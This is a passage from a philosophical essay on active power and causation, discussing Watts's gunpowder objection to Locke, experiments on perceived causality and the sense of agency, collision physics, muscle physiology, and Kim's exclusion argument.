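Even if bodies have real powers, it doesn't follow that they begin changes in Locke's strict sense. Sugar can have a real power to dissolve and still not dissolve until someone puts it in tea.

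### Watts's gunpowder

In *Remarks on Mr. Locke's Essay*, the hymn-writer and minister Isaac Watts criticized the claim that bodies only pass motion on. He was inclined to think that children get the idea of active power more from seeing the wind shake trees or fire burn wood than from reflecting on their wills. Reid later suggested nearly the reverse. Watts did not press the point, though, and was more interested in the principle, which he called Cartesian, that a body can communicate no more motion than it has.

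Watts asks us to imagine a town with many houses and churches, and connected barrels of gunpowder in the cellars. A single spark falls into one barrel, the town collapses, and people hear the blast twenty or thirty miles away. The stone, timber and air have far more motion than the spark could have contained. Watts asks how anyone who accepts the principle can explain this, and whether the example proves it false.

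A Cartesian could reply that the powder was already full of tiny hidden motions and that the spark merely released them. This would preserve the idea that motion never comes from nothing, but not the idea that a cause can bring about only as much as it brings with it. Today we would say that the energy was in the powder and that the spark was a trigger, a cause that releases energy stored elsewhere rather than supplying it.

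For both cases we can write

E(effect) ≤ E(cause) + E(stored),

where the terms are the energy of the effect, the energy that the cause brings with it, and the energy already stored in the thing it acts on. When one billiard ball strikes another, no significant amount is stored, so the second ball can leave with no more energy than the first one brought. With gunpowder, nearly everything comes from the store. A kilogram of it releases about three million joules, while a spark from a flint may carry less than one.

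We can tell the two sorts of cause apart by varying their strength. If the first ball arrives at half the speed, the second leaves at half the speed. If the spark is half as hot but still lights the powder, the explosion does just as much damage to the town, whereas halving the powder roughly halves the explosion.

Leibniz had already noticed that a force can be present before there is motion. He called the force of a stretched elastic body "dead" and the force of a moving body "live". A bent bow has dead force and acquires live force as it springs back. The archer does the work earlier, when he bends the bow, and does not push the arrow when he lets go of the string.

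### Where the stored force came from

The example of the archer suggests the best reply on Locke's behalf. The bow can drive the arrow only because someone bent it. The charcoal in gunpowder comes from trees, which got their energy from the sun. The lead balls can fall together only because something had separated them, and even Leibniz's inflated balls spring apart with force that they brought to the collision. On this view, a body's store is motion that it received earlier and has not yet passed on. Watts has shown that a body can pass on far more than it received a moment ago, but he has not shown that this can exceed the total it has received over time.

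I think this reply succeeds against anyone who offers the explosion as an absolute beginning. But it applies equally to human bodies. If the powder is passive because its energy came from elsewhere, then so is a girl's arm when she lifts her schoolbag. Her muscles got their energy from her breakfast, and the wheat in her breakfast got it from sunlight. Her nerve signals release that energy but supply hardly any of it.

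Locke might reply that he meant her mind, which decides when the arm moves but need not supply the energy. Her willing is then a trigger, and it differs from the spark in some way other than the one Locke gave, which was that minds begin motion while bodies only pass it on. If uneasiness moved her to will the motion, her willing also had a trigger.

Locke could not say that a power is a person's own only if she never received it from anything else, because he believed that God made every finite spirit and gave it whatever power it has. By that rule only God would be active, which was Malebranche's conclusion and one Locke did not accept. If a man lights a fuse and the fuse sets off the powder, neither supplied the energy that knocks down the houses. Most of us would still say that the man, not the fuse, blew up the town, so we must have some reason other than who supplied the energy.

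## What experiments show about acting and about seeing collisions

Many of the philosophers' arguments depend on what someone noticed when he raised his arm or watched one ball hit another. Locke thought he noticed a motion beginning, Maine de Biran thought he felt himself causing it, and Hume found no impression of power in either acting or watching. Psychologists have since tested such reports on people with no theory to defend. Their experiments bear on whether we ever experience one thing as making another happen, and whether that experience is clearer when we act or when we watch.

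### One square hits another

In 1946, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published the classic experiments on how people see collisions. In his main display, a black square moves up to a stationary red square and stops on contact. The red square immediately moves off at the same speed. Michotte made the squares by painting thick lines on rotating discs and hiding all but a narrow slit, so nothing in the display pushed anything. His observers still saw the black square knock the red one into motion, which he called the launching effect. If the two squares moved on together after contact, observers saw the black one push or carry the red one, which he called entraining.

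Michotte, quoted in *seeing causes*, says that we can get the idea of cause from such impressions as simply as we get the idea of shape from seeing shapes. The English philosopher Peter Strawson held a similar view about seeing a boulder flatten a hut.

The launching effect depends on timing. According to *The psychophysics of bouncing*, Michotte's observers saw a clear launch when the red square left within about 70 milliseconds of contact, and the impression weakened after that. With a delay of around 98 milliseconds, they mostly saw the red square stick for a moment before leaving, and at 154 milliseconds they no longer saw a launch.

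In many of Michotte's experiments, though, the only observers were Michotte himself and perhaps two colleagues. Peter White (2025), in *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality*, therefore ran fourteen experiments based on Michotte's, with two groups of 50 students who knew nothing about the subject. In the delay experiment, one group rated how far they agreed with three descriptions of what they saw. These are some of the average ratings out of 10:

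| Delay (milliseconds) | Black made red move by bumping into it | The same, but red briefly stuck to black | Red moved independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.54 | 1.84 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 7.52 | 4.00 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 5.16 | 7.20 | 1.90 |
| 150 | 5.14 | 8.24 | 2.22 |
| 200 | 4.70 | 8.10 | 2.70 |

The ratings for launching fell quickly at first, as Michotte would have expected, but then stayed near the middle of the scale. Even at 200 milliseconds, few students thought the red square had moved on its own. White acknowledges that they may no longer have seen a launch and merely concluded that the black square must have been responsible. An earlier finding by Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues fits this possibility. Viewers who saw a launch with a 250-millisecond delay before any other display rated it above 60 on a 101-point scale, but after seeing an ordinary launch they rated the delayed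 one below the midpoint, so their standards seem to have changed more than their perception.

There is better evidence that people see the ordinary launch as causal rather than just infer that it is. Pieter Moors and colleagues showed a flickering pattern to one eye, which temporarily hides whatever is shown to the other. Launches shown to the other eye became visible sooner than similar displays without a launch, even though viewers only had to report when they saw anything. So the visual system apparently processes launches differently before the viewer can think about them.

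People do not perceive launches very accurately, however. Colliding bodies push equally hard on each other, but viewers hardly ever see the red square as stopping the black one, and they tend to see the black square as exerting more force than the red. This matters for Locke's claim that a struck ball undergoes a "bare passion", because the ball would look passive whether or not it was.

The impression also depends on what the red square does, so a viewer cannot have it until the red square has moved or failed to move. So although Michotte may have found an impression of causing, he did not find the impression of power that Hume was looking for, which would be an impression of something in the black square from which we could tell in advance what would happen.

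### What infants make of a collision

If we can get the impression of causing from watching alone, children might have it before they have had much practice moving things. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, report that three-month-olds show surprise when a person reaches for an object and it changes without being touched. In their view, infants have a rich understanding by six months of how one object sets another in motion by hitting it.

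Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble devised the best-known test of this in 1987. They showed one group of six-month-olds a film of a launch repeatedly until the infants lost interest, then ran the film backwards. A second group saw the same thing, except that the second object paused before it moved. Reversing either film changes the direction of movement, but if infants see the launch as one object acting on another, reversing it also swaps which object acts and which is acted on. Leslie and Keeble therefore predicted that the first group would recover more interest than the second, and it did.

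The lecture notes *Detecting Launching* explain this reasoning but caution that the result shows only that infants treat the two films differently. We have to guess what the difference is like for them. Adults can tell us what they see, but their words may go beyond it, since people also describe triangles moving on a screen as if they were characters in a story. This is a fair warning, though the reversal test is harder to explain away than a preference for one film. An infant who noticed only that one movement was smoother would have no obvious reason to care more about its reversal.

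Newborns look more at direct launches than at some interrupted ones, according to *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*. This preference does not show that they distinguish the object that acts from the one it acts on, because they may simply like continuous movement.

### Whether the force we see comes from the force we feel

Peter White has proposed that we see collisions as causal because we have pushed and pulled things ourselves. He points out that the sensors in our skin and joints respond to mechanical energy, so they give us the nearest thing we have to an experience of force. On his account, we store memories of what it looked and felt like to act on objects. When we later see squares moving in a similar way, the sight activates those memories, and the remembered feeling becomes the force we seem to see.

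If White is right, his proposal would considerably help those who think acting is the clearer case. Berkeley and Reid thought that people who describe bodies as active are borrowing from their own experience, but they relied mainly on introspection and on how people talk. White's proposal explains how this borrowing might work, and it could explain why we see a launch without thinking about ourselves. Michotte's impressions would then be real, but they would no longer be an independent source of the idea of causing.

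The proposal fits Biran better than Berkeley, because the experience is of a hand pressing against something, not of a bare act of will. A defender of contact could even claim it as support, since a hand pushing a cup is one body pushing another. Phillip Wolff and Jason Shepard have suggested a variant in which the idea of force comes from feeling things push on *us*. A child's own will would then play no special part in how she got the idea.

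Entraining provides some of the best evidence for White's version. In the usual display, a black square reaches a red one and the two move on together at the black square's original speed. Inanimate objects could do this only if the red one had no mass and stuck to the black one. But a hand can push a cup along at a steady speed, because the muscles keep supplying force. White also found that many displays gave people a strong impression of pulling, which is common when people handle things but rare between inanimate objects.

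A launch also stops looking like a launch when the movements around it are unusual. In White's study, the ordinary display scored 8.62 for launching, but the score fell to 2.88 when the red square was one of several objects making similar movements in turn, and to 3.84 when the red square had already been moving back and forth. An inborn detector that responded to any close, prompt contact should still have responded, whereas we have probably never pushed anything that behaved like this. But a detector could also be sensitive to what surrounds a collision, so the result counts only against the simplest kind.

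Wolff and Shepard tested the link with touch more directly. People watched a marble hit another marble, or roll without hitting anything, and then felt a force through a handheld device. They responded to the force faster after seeing a collision. Seeing a collision did not change how quickly they responded to a sound or a flash, so it seems to have prepared them specifically for force. This shows that seeing and feeling are connected, but it doesn't show which came first.

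Chase, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing, hearing, and feeling causation*, looked for an influence in the other direction. Their participants watched a blue train run up to a red train, which then moved, and decided whether the blue train had caused the red one to move. A sideways force on the hand during the red train's movement made them more likely to say that it had. But the biggest gain came from adding any second sense to vision, and Chase and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even a change of colour had a similar effect to a sound. So touch may help because an extra signal is further evidence that something happened, and not because our idea of causing comes from touch.

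*On the link between phenomenal causality and personality dominance* reports that people with dominant personalities perceived more causality in collisions, and takes this as evidence that our understanding of causality is based on action. But the result may only show that such people give more confident answers.

The infant studies are the main difficulty for White. Leslie concluded from an earlier series of tests that infants about 30 weeks old take in a launch in a way that is "perceptual and not specifically motor-based". Infants of that age have already handled some objects, so action may still contribute. In 2012 David Rakison and Lauren Krogh gave some four-and-a-half-month-olds mittens that stuck to balls, which let them move the balls before they could grasp properly. Those infants then treated launches as causal, while infants with ordinary mittens did not. So acting can bring the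 impression on earlier, but it may not supply what the impression contains, since moving balls also gives infants a reason to watch them closely.

White's own experiments raise a further difficulty for his account. *Perceived causality and perceived force* (White, 2014) reports four experiments in which people's impressions of how much one object caused another to move diverged strongly from their impressions of how much force it used. If the impression of causing were simply remembered force, the two should vary together. White could reply that they draw on different parts of the same memories, but he acknowledges that his account doesn't specify exactly which experiences we store, which makes it hard to test.

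### An arm that somebody else is holding

If White is right, what we feel when we act matters a good deal. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quotes an 1855 report by the French physician Octave Landry about a patient who had lost the feeling in his limbs. With his eyes closed, the man could move a limb when asked but could not tell how far it had gone, or even whether it had moved. If Landry stopped the movement, the patient did not notice and thought his limb was where he had meant to put it.

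Another patient, a boy whose only working senses were one eye and one ear, thought he was opening and shutting his hand while someone held his fingers still. Healthy people can make a milder version of this mistake. In one test, people rest a palm on a table with the forefinger hanging over the edge and bent as far as it will go, then try to bend it further without looking. The finger cannot move, but James found that at least half of those who tried thought they felt it move.

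Landry's patient is a harder case than Hume's man with palsy for anyone who thinks we feel our power to move our bodies. The man with palsy notices that he has failed to move, so one could suppose that success feels different, but Landry's patient thinks he has moved when he hasn't. James explains this mistake by habit. The feeling of movement has followed the will to move all our lives, so the mind supplies that feeling when no sensation contradicts it. He gives the same explanation for people who feel themselves wiggling the toes of an amputated foot.

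However, people who fail to move a limb don't always think they have moved it. James quotes the physician Charlton Bastian, who wrote in 1869 that a man with completely paralysed legs is aware of willing to move them but feels only powerlessness, with no sense of spending energy. James and Bastian took this to show that the sense of energy comes from the working muscles, and so is missing when they don't work. The case could also encourage someone who thinks that effective willing has its own feeling.

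James generalises this, arguing that we feel only what comes back from the body, along with memories of such feelings. Several leading psychologists of his day believed instead that we feel energy going out from the brain to the muscles. James cites Hugo Münsterberg, who noticed a tension on the right side of his head whenever he moved his right arm. If Münsterberg had been feeling the outgoing signal, the tension should have been on the left, since the left side of the brain controls the right arm.

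If James is right, Biran's feeling of effort is a feeling of strained muscles, not of the will at work. But James may have gone too far. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that people felt a limb move when magnetic pulses stimulated areas of the brain that control movement, even when a nerve block had cut off signals to and from the limb. So not every feeling of movement comes from the limb at that moment. James could still say that the pulses revived a memory.

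In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) report that stimulating the brain made patients mistaken about whether they had moved. They applied weak currents to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong wish to move a hand or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, patients believed they had done so, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity. One patient said he had moved his mouth and talked, and asked what he had said. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients' limbs and mouths did move, but the patients denied it.

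So a person can be convinced that he has moved when he has not, and can move without feeling that he has. Most of these patients had brain tumours, and nobody's everyday experience is like this. But the conviction and the movement evidently depend on partly different processes, so we cannot assume that the conviction directly shows how the movement comes about.

### Taking the credit

These patients were wrong about whether a movement had happened. People may also know that something moved but be wrong about whether they caused it. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, tried to produce this second error in healthy students. A student and a second person, who was secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a pointer around a picture of many small objects, stopping every half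 minute or so. The student heard words through headphones, and on some trials the accomplice had instructions to force a stop on a particular object, such as a swan.

If the student heard the word "swan" one or five seconds before the forced stop, he tended to rate his intention to stop there at about 60 out of 100. If he heard it thirty seconds before or one second after, the rating was about 45. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that we do not perceive our will producing an action, but infer that it did when a suitable thought comes shortly before the action and we can see no other cause.

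The experiment supports only a weaker claim. The student's fingers were also on the board, so he may have helped with some of the stops, and a rating of 60 does not suggest he was sure he had intended a stop. The experiment does show that the timing of a thought can affect how much people think they intended an action. So the sense of having done something seems rather like the launching effect, which also depends on timing and can occur when nothing has pushed anything.

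In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002), Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key, hear a tone a quarter of a second later, and use a rotating clock hand to report when each event had happened. Compared with trials in which only one of the two events occurred, people placed the key press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the act and its effect seemed closer together than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed about 58 milliseconds further apart. The shortening therefore seemed special to voluntary movement. The researchers called it "intentional binding", and many others began using it to measure the sense of agency.

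Later work suggests that the name was a mistake. *To Bind or Not to Bind?* describes experiments in which Marc Buehner found that people also expect an event earlier when they understand that a machine is causing it. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* cites a study of four- to eleven-year-olds in which it made no significant difference whether the child or a machine started the sequence. Some studies of adults have found a larger effect for a person's own actions, and others have not. According to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, the shortening disappears when people are led to believe that their act did not cause the tone.

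*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an explanation that doesn't involve intention for why the magnetic pulse made the twitch and the tone seem further apart in time. On this model, people expect a certain interval between a cause and its effect, and they adjust what they perceive towards it. If they notice the twitch late, the gap before the tone at first seems too short, and the adjustment lengthens it. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* also argues that causal inference explains the reversal better than intention does, and that intention has only a small effect when researchers find one at all.

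If this is right, the shortening of perceived time gives acting no advantage over watching. The shortening seems to come from believing that one thing caused another, and a person can believe that about a machine. Watching a launch can also shorten perceived distance. When a stationary object fills the gap between Michotte's squares, people judge the gap smaller than in a similar display without a launch.

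### When an intention seems to happen

The American physiologist Benjamin Libet used a similar clock in 1983. He found that brain activity began to build up about half a second before people moved a finger, but people reported deciding to move only about a fifth of a second before the movement. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided before the person was aware of it. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues pointed out that brain activity also drifts up and down at random. If people tend to move when it happens to drift past a threshold, then averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement will show a gradual rise, even if nothing settled that the person would move until shortly before they did. So the rise Libet recorded need not be an unconscious decision.

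The times that people report may also be unreliable. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025), a paralysed participant had an implant that detected his intention to close his hand and then stimulated the muscles to close it. When the system worked normally, the intention seemed to him to come 71 milliseconds before the movement. When the researchers prevented the movement but still played the tone that usually followed it, the intention seemed to come about 200 milliseconds earlier than normal. When they closed his hand without his intending it, the movement seemed to come about 170 milliseconds later than normal.

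This is one person with a very unusual way of moving, but he placed the same kind of intention at different times depending on what happened after it. This is a problem for Libet's use of reported times and also affects Locke's appeal to the experience of beginning a motion. If he is at all typical, the order of events we remember is partly put together afterwards.

### What an experience that can mislead us is good for

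Our idea of causing could still come from acting or from watching. As with Reid's conviction of our own power, an experience can give us an idea even if the experience is mistaken. Michotte's squares could give someone the idea of one thing moving another, and Landry's patient could have got it from seeming to make a movement that did not take place.

The same experiences are much weaker as evidence that we have a power. Let E be a man's experience of raising his arm, and let W be the claim that his willing has a power to raise it. Then E supports W only if

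P(E | W) > P(E | not W),

that is, only if he is more likely to have the experience when his willing has the power than when it does not. In everyday life the experience is very good evidence that his arm went up, because it takes numbness or an electrode to separate the two. But Malebranche and Hume never doubted that arms go up when people will them to, and if it is God who moves the arm, the man would have E exactly as often. The errors add that he can have much the same experience when nothing moves the arm at all, so we do not need a power in order to explain it.

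Michotte's experiments give little support to the view that we understand collisions better than we understand how a mind moves a body. The squares in them do nothing to each other, so the impression that one moves the other is always mistaken.

Other results could still favour one side. If people who had never been able to push or feel anything saw launches as the rest of us do, and distinguished the object that acts from the one it acts on, watching alone would be a source of the idea. That would favour Michotte and those who find contact clear. White's proposal would gain support if such people saw only movements, or if infants' impressions of pushing and pulling each appeared soon after they learned to do that action themselves.

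A test of felt power would be harder to arrange, but an implant like the one in the 2025 study might make it possible. On some trials the participant's own intention would close his hand. On others a computer would close it at the moment he intended to, whether or not the implant had detected anything. The timing and the feeling in the hand would have to be the same in both. If he could reliably tell which trials were his own, that would count against Hume, because he would be aware of something in successful willing besides the trying and the movement. If he couldn't, the result would favour Hume. Even if he could tell, the test would not be conclusive, since he might be noticing some other brain signal that happened to accompany the working connection.

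No result of this kind seems likely to count for or against Leibniz or Priestley. They based their arguments for the powers of bodies on how bodies behave, and did not claim that we can see or feel those powers.

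## What science explains of a collision and of a voluntary movement

Physiologists found out how the heart pumps blood even though nobody perceives a power in their own heart. So even if Hume is right about what we perceive, we might still be able to explain how pushes and decisions move bodies. Locke thought in 1689 that nobody could explain either. Physicists and physiologists have since explained a large part of both, but each explanation leaves something different unexplained.

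### The sums of a collision

Suppose a 1 kg steel ball slides at 2 metres per second into a 3 kg steel ball at rest, head on, and the collision turns no energy into heat or sound. Let u and v be the velocities of the first and second ball afterwards, with a minus sign for backward motion. Total momentum and total kinetic energy stay the same, so

u + 3v = 2 and ½u² + (3/2)v² = 2.

Putting u = 2 − 3v into the energy equation gives 12v² = 12v, which has two solutions. If v = 0, then u = 2, so the first ball keeps its speed and the second stays where it is. If v = 1, then u = −1, so the first ball bounces back at 1 metre per second and the second moves forward at the same speed. In the second solution, the momentum is −1 + 3 = 2 and the energy is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 joules, both the same as before the collision.

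The conservation laws are therefore consistent with a miss as well as a hit. The balls' solidity rules out the first solution, which would require one ball to pass through the other. Solidity alone allows many outcomes and the conservation laws alone allow two, but only one outcome satisfies both.

### Which ball does the striking

Leibniz argued that there is no fact about which of two colliding bodies strikes the other. We can check this by describing the same collision as three people would measure it, one standing on the floor and two moving past at a steady speed.

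| Observer | First ball, before and after (m/s) | Second ball, before and after (m/s) | Change in the first ball's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on the floor | 2, then −1 | 0, then 1 | loses 1.5 joules |
| Moving forward at 2 m/s | 0, then −3 | −2, then −1 | gains 4.5 joules |
| Moving forward at 0.5 m/s | 1.5, then −1.5 | −0.5, then 0.5 | none |

The second observer moves with the first ball until the collision, so she sees that ball at rest and the heavier one running into it. Momentum and energy are conserved for her too. The momentum is −6 before and −3 − 3 = −6 after, and the energy is 6 joules both times. The third observer sees each ball reverse direction at the same speed, so neither gains energy.

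David Fair proposed that causing is a flow of energy from cause to effect. If so, which ball was the cause would depend on the observer, and for the third observer there would be no cause. All three observers agree that each ball's momentum changes by 3 units, but the changes are equal and opposite, so they don't single out either ball as the active one.

A player pushed the first ball and nobody pushed the second. All three observers would agree on this, because they measure the same accelerations even though they measure different speeds. But the push happened before the balls met. It is hard to defend the idea that in the collision itself one ball acts and the other is only acted on.

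### What happens where the balls touch

Steel balls of this size stay in contact for about a fifth of a millisecond and squeeze each other by roughly a tenth of a millimetre. To change each other's momentum by 3 units in that time, they must push with an average force of about 15,000 newtons, the weight of a family car. When they are most compressed, both balls are moving at 0.5 metres per second, and the steel stores 1.5 of the 2 joules before springing back.

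The steel resists partly because its electrons are negatively charged and repel one another. Wolfgang Pauli's rule in quantum mechanics, that no two electrons can occupy the same state, also contributes. Squeezing atoms together forces some electrons into higher-energy states, which takes work. In the late 1960s Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved that ordinary matter would collapse without Pauli's rule, however strongly its electrons repelled each other.

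At slightly larger distances the atoms attract, which is why steel holds together. So the same account covers cohesion and impulse, which Locke treated as separate mysteries. Priestley had guessed roughly this, though he could not have known about electrons. It also makes some progress with Locke's question about what holds the parts of the cement together, since electrons, as far as anyone knows, have no parts. (Atomic nuclei do, and other forces hold those together.)

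Physics can also say why one ball gains exactly what the other loses. Let x₁ and x₂ be the balls' positions, and suppose the energy V stored between them depends only on the gap, x₂ − x₁. The force on each ball is the rate at which V falls as that ball moves. Moving the first ball a little to the right narrows the gap exactly as much as moving the second a little to the left, so

F₁ = −∂V/∂x₁ = ∂V/∂x₂ = −F₂.

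Equal and opposite forces act for the same length of time, so they produce equal and opposite changes of momentum. The mathematician Emmy Noether showed in 1918 that, more generally, a system's momentum is conserved if the laws governing it are the same everywhere in space. This answers Henry More better than Descartes did, because nothing has to leave one ball and enter the other. Both changes follow from one fact about the gap between them.

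Physicists explain why the stored energy depends on the gap in this way by referring to charge and Pauli's rule. If we ask why like charges repel, they can offer a deeper theory, but it has its own basic laws, and eventually they can say only that this is how things behave. We also can't learn from the laws of mechanics which state brings about the other. A film of the collision run backwards would show two balls approaching each other, each at 1 metre per second, after which the heavy one would stop and the light one would leave at 2 metres per second. That collision is also possible. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that advanced physics has no use for the notion of cause, partly because its equations hold equally well in both directions of time.

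### From the motor cortex to the finger

Malebranche and Hume both relied on the fact that a man who moves his finger knows nothing about what happens inside his arm. Physiologists now know a good deal about this. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of the impulse in a frog's nerve at about 27 metres per second, although some of his contemporaries had thought it too fast to measure.

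In a person, the last stage in the brain is usually the motor cortex, a strip of tissue across the top of the head. When a large neuron there fires, an electrical impulse runs down its fibre, crosses to the other side of the body at the base of the brain, and reaches the spinal cord at the bottom of the neck after about 7 milliseconds. There the fibre releases a chemical onto a motor neuron. One impulse is rarely enough to make the motor neuron fire, because it adds up signals from many sources and must reach a threshold.

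The motor neuron in the spinal cord then sends its own impulse down the arm. At the muscle, the nerve ending releases acetylcholine, which crosses a gap of about 50 millionths of a millimetre and starts a new impulse in the muscle fibre. This impulse makes stores inside the fibre release calcium. When a magnetic pulse stimulates the motor cortex, electrodes over a small muscle in the hand record a response roughly 20 milliseconds later. In a voluntary movement, the finger begins to move some tens of milliseconds after the first firing in the motor cortex.

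The nerve signal supplies hardly any of the energy for the movement. Raising a 40-gram finger by 3 centimetres takes about a hundredth of a joule. Sending one impulse the length of a motor nerve fibre takes roughly a billionth of a joule, so if a hundred fibres carry five impulses each, the signals use half a millionth of a joule. Lifting the finger takes about twenty thousand times as much. These are rough estimates, but the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a factor of a hundred.

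The rest comes from ATP, a molecule the muscle makes from food. A muscle fibre contains thick filaments of the protein myosin, whose tiny heads pull on thinner filaments beside them. Before the signal arrives, each head has split a molecule of ATP and used the energy to bend into a cocked position.

So the nerve impulse is a trigger, like the spark in Watts's gunpowder, but each impulse sets off only one brief twitch in the fibres its neuron serves. The nervous system controls how hard the muscle pulls by varying how many neurons fire and how often. Although a hotter spark doesn't make the explosion stronger, extra impulses usually make the muscle pull harder.

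### Causing by taking something away

The myosin heads are ready before the signal comes, but in a resting muscle a thread-like protein covers the places on the thin filament where they would attach. Calcium binds to a second protein, which shifts the thread aside, and the heads attach and pull. Calcium therefore triggers the contraction by removing an obstacle, not by pushing the filaments.

In *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer used cases of this kind against theories that require a physical connection from cause to effect, such as those of Salmon and Dowe. Dowe's theory requires an exchange of a conserved quantity. Such exchanges occur all the way from the cortex to the thread, which moves when the calcium binds. But the thread contributes to the pull only by being out of the way. If a cause always had to transfer something to its effect, the signal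 from the brain would not cause the muscle to contract, and no one's decision would ever cause their finger to move.

Muscle is not a special case. A nerve impulse travels because channels in the fibre's membrane open and let in sodium that was already under pressure to enter. A gun fires because pulling the trigger withdraws the catch that was holding back the hammer. If removing a catch did not count as causing, Reid's murderer would not have caused his victim's death.

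Dowe answers that such cases are "quasi-causation", which is not strictly causation but can be treated as causation for most purposes. This saves the theory, but it implies that no human being has ever, strictly speaking, caused anything by moving. A defender could also say that the cocked heads are the real cause of the contraction and that moving the thread is only a condition. Yet physiologists can strip the membrane from a muscle fibre, supply it with ATP, and make it contract or relax by adding or removing calcium. It would be odd to deny that the calcium makes the fibre contract.

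Schaffer concluded that a theory of causation must include a Humean component, which concerns whether one event is necessary or sufficient for another, even when nothing connects the two. If so, a collision is a poor model for causes in general, because it is the special case in which the thing that makes the difference also does the pushing.

### Where the intention comes in

The person's intention to bend her finger does not appear in this account. As the philosopher Eric Marcus points out, we take for granted both that her hand rises because she means it to and that physiology could explain its rising, but once we picture the physiological process, it is hard to see what part her intention plays.

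Recording earlier activity in the brain gives us more neural events. Neuroscience News reports that in 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded single neurons in people's frontal cortex and found activity related to a movement up to a second before the person felt the intention to make it. Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, also found that parts of the cortex encode a movement before the person is aware of choosing it. But they traced this early activity to the person's choice to take part in the experiment, and concluded that it carried out a choice rather than predetermining one.

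Such findings show when certain neurons fire, but not how the firing is related to the intention. The intention might be the neural activity itself, something distinct that depends on the activity, a by-product of it that has no effects, or a state of an immaterial mind that acts on the brain. The first three possibilities would produce the same recordings. The last should eventually show up as a neural event without a sufficient physical cause, but nobody has tracked all the influences on even one human neuron during a decision.

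### Whether the physical world is closed

Most philosophers who write about this expect that no such event will be found. They accept causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (Some writers call this "completeness" and keep "closure" for the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes.) If physics involves chance, the claim is that earlier physical events fix the probabilities of later ones.

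One argument for closure appeals to conservation laws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Descartes thought the mind could change a body's direction without changing its speed, and so without changing the amount of motion in the world. Leibniz objected that momentum, which depends on direction, is also conserved, and this seemed to leave the mind no way to affect how a body moves.

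The argument is weaker than it looks. Conservation laws apply to systems that nothing outside acts on. If a soul pushed a neuron, the brain's momentum would change, as it does when somebody bumps into a door frame, and no law would be broken unless we had already assumed that souls never push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) lists several other replies. C. D. Broad suggested that a soul might only redistribute the brain's energy, and W. D. Hart suggested that there might be a mental form of energy, conserved along with the rest. Edward Averill and B. F. Keating looked for a law weak enough for physicists to have confirmed it but strong enough to rule out souls acting on the brain, and did not find one.

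Measurements in people do not settle the matter either. Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict shut volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time and found that the energy in their food closely matched the heat and work they produced. But a person uses about ten million joules a day, so an error of 0.1 per cent would be ten thousand joules. Opening a single channel in a nerve membrane takes perhaps 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If a soul worked by opening a few channels, no experiment of this kind could detect it.

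A better argument is that scientists have explained a great many physical events, including events in nerves and muscles, without ever needing a separate mental cause. This is good evidence but not proof. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that if closure conflicts with our everyday explanations of what people do, we should give up closure. Others point to apparent gaps in quantum physics that minds might fill, though a gap alone is not evidence that a mind fills it.

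### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, who also raised the pairing problem, used closure to argue against a popular compromise. Many philosophers hold that an intention is not the same thing as any neural event but depends on one completely, so that there could be no difference in what someone intends without some physical difference. They call this dependence supervenience, and the view non-reductive physicalism. Applied to the finger, the argument runs as follows:

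1. A person's intention to bend her finger causes the finger to bend.
2. The bending has a sufficient physical cause, N, which is an event in her brain. (This follows from causal closure.)
3. The intention is not identical with N or with any other physical event.
4. An event that has a sufficient cause at a given time has no other cause at that time, unless it is overdetermined.
5. The bending is not overdetermined.
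6. So, by 2 to 5, the intention does not cause the bending, which contradicts 1.

An event is overdetermined if two independent causes would each have been enough to produce it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a house that burns down because a lit match falls in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof. It would be strange if every human action were overdetermined, and an intention that depends on N is not independent of it, as overdetermination requires. Premise 4 has to exclude partial causes as well as sufficient ones, because otherwise the intention could be a second, partial cause of the bending.

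At least one of the premises must be false. Someone who thinks the mind is a by-product denies premise 1, and a dualist like Descartes denies premise 2. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* describes a family of arguments that keep the other premises but deny premise 3, concluding that at least some mental events are physical events. The usual objection is that the same mental state can occur in very different brains. A hungry shark and a hungry man both want fish, though their brains are quite unlike, so wanting fish can't be one particular kind of neural activity. A reductionist can answer that human hunger and shark hunger are two kinds of state that share a name.

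The argument may also prove too much. Atoms in the 1 kg ball repel atoms in the 3 kg ball, and this is sufficient to make the 3 kg ball move. If a sufficient cause at one level rules out causes at another, it seems that the 1 kg ball didn't move the 3 kg ball. Kim can say that the ball just is its atoms, arranged in a certain way. But then he has to either explain why we can't say the same about an intention and its neurons or accept that we can, which is the conclusion he leaned towards.

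### What would have changed the movement

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what a cause is. In *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, Woodward (2008) applies an "interventionist" theory to the exclusion argument. On this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The change must come from outside and not affect the second by some other route. Medical researchers reason this way when they assign a drug at random and compare the patients who get it with those who don't.

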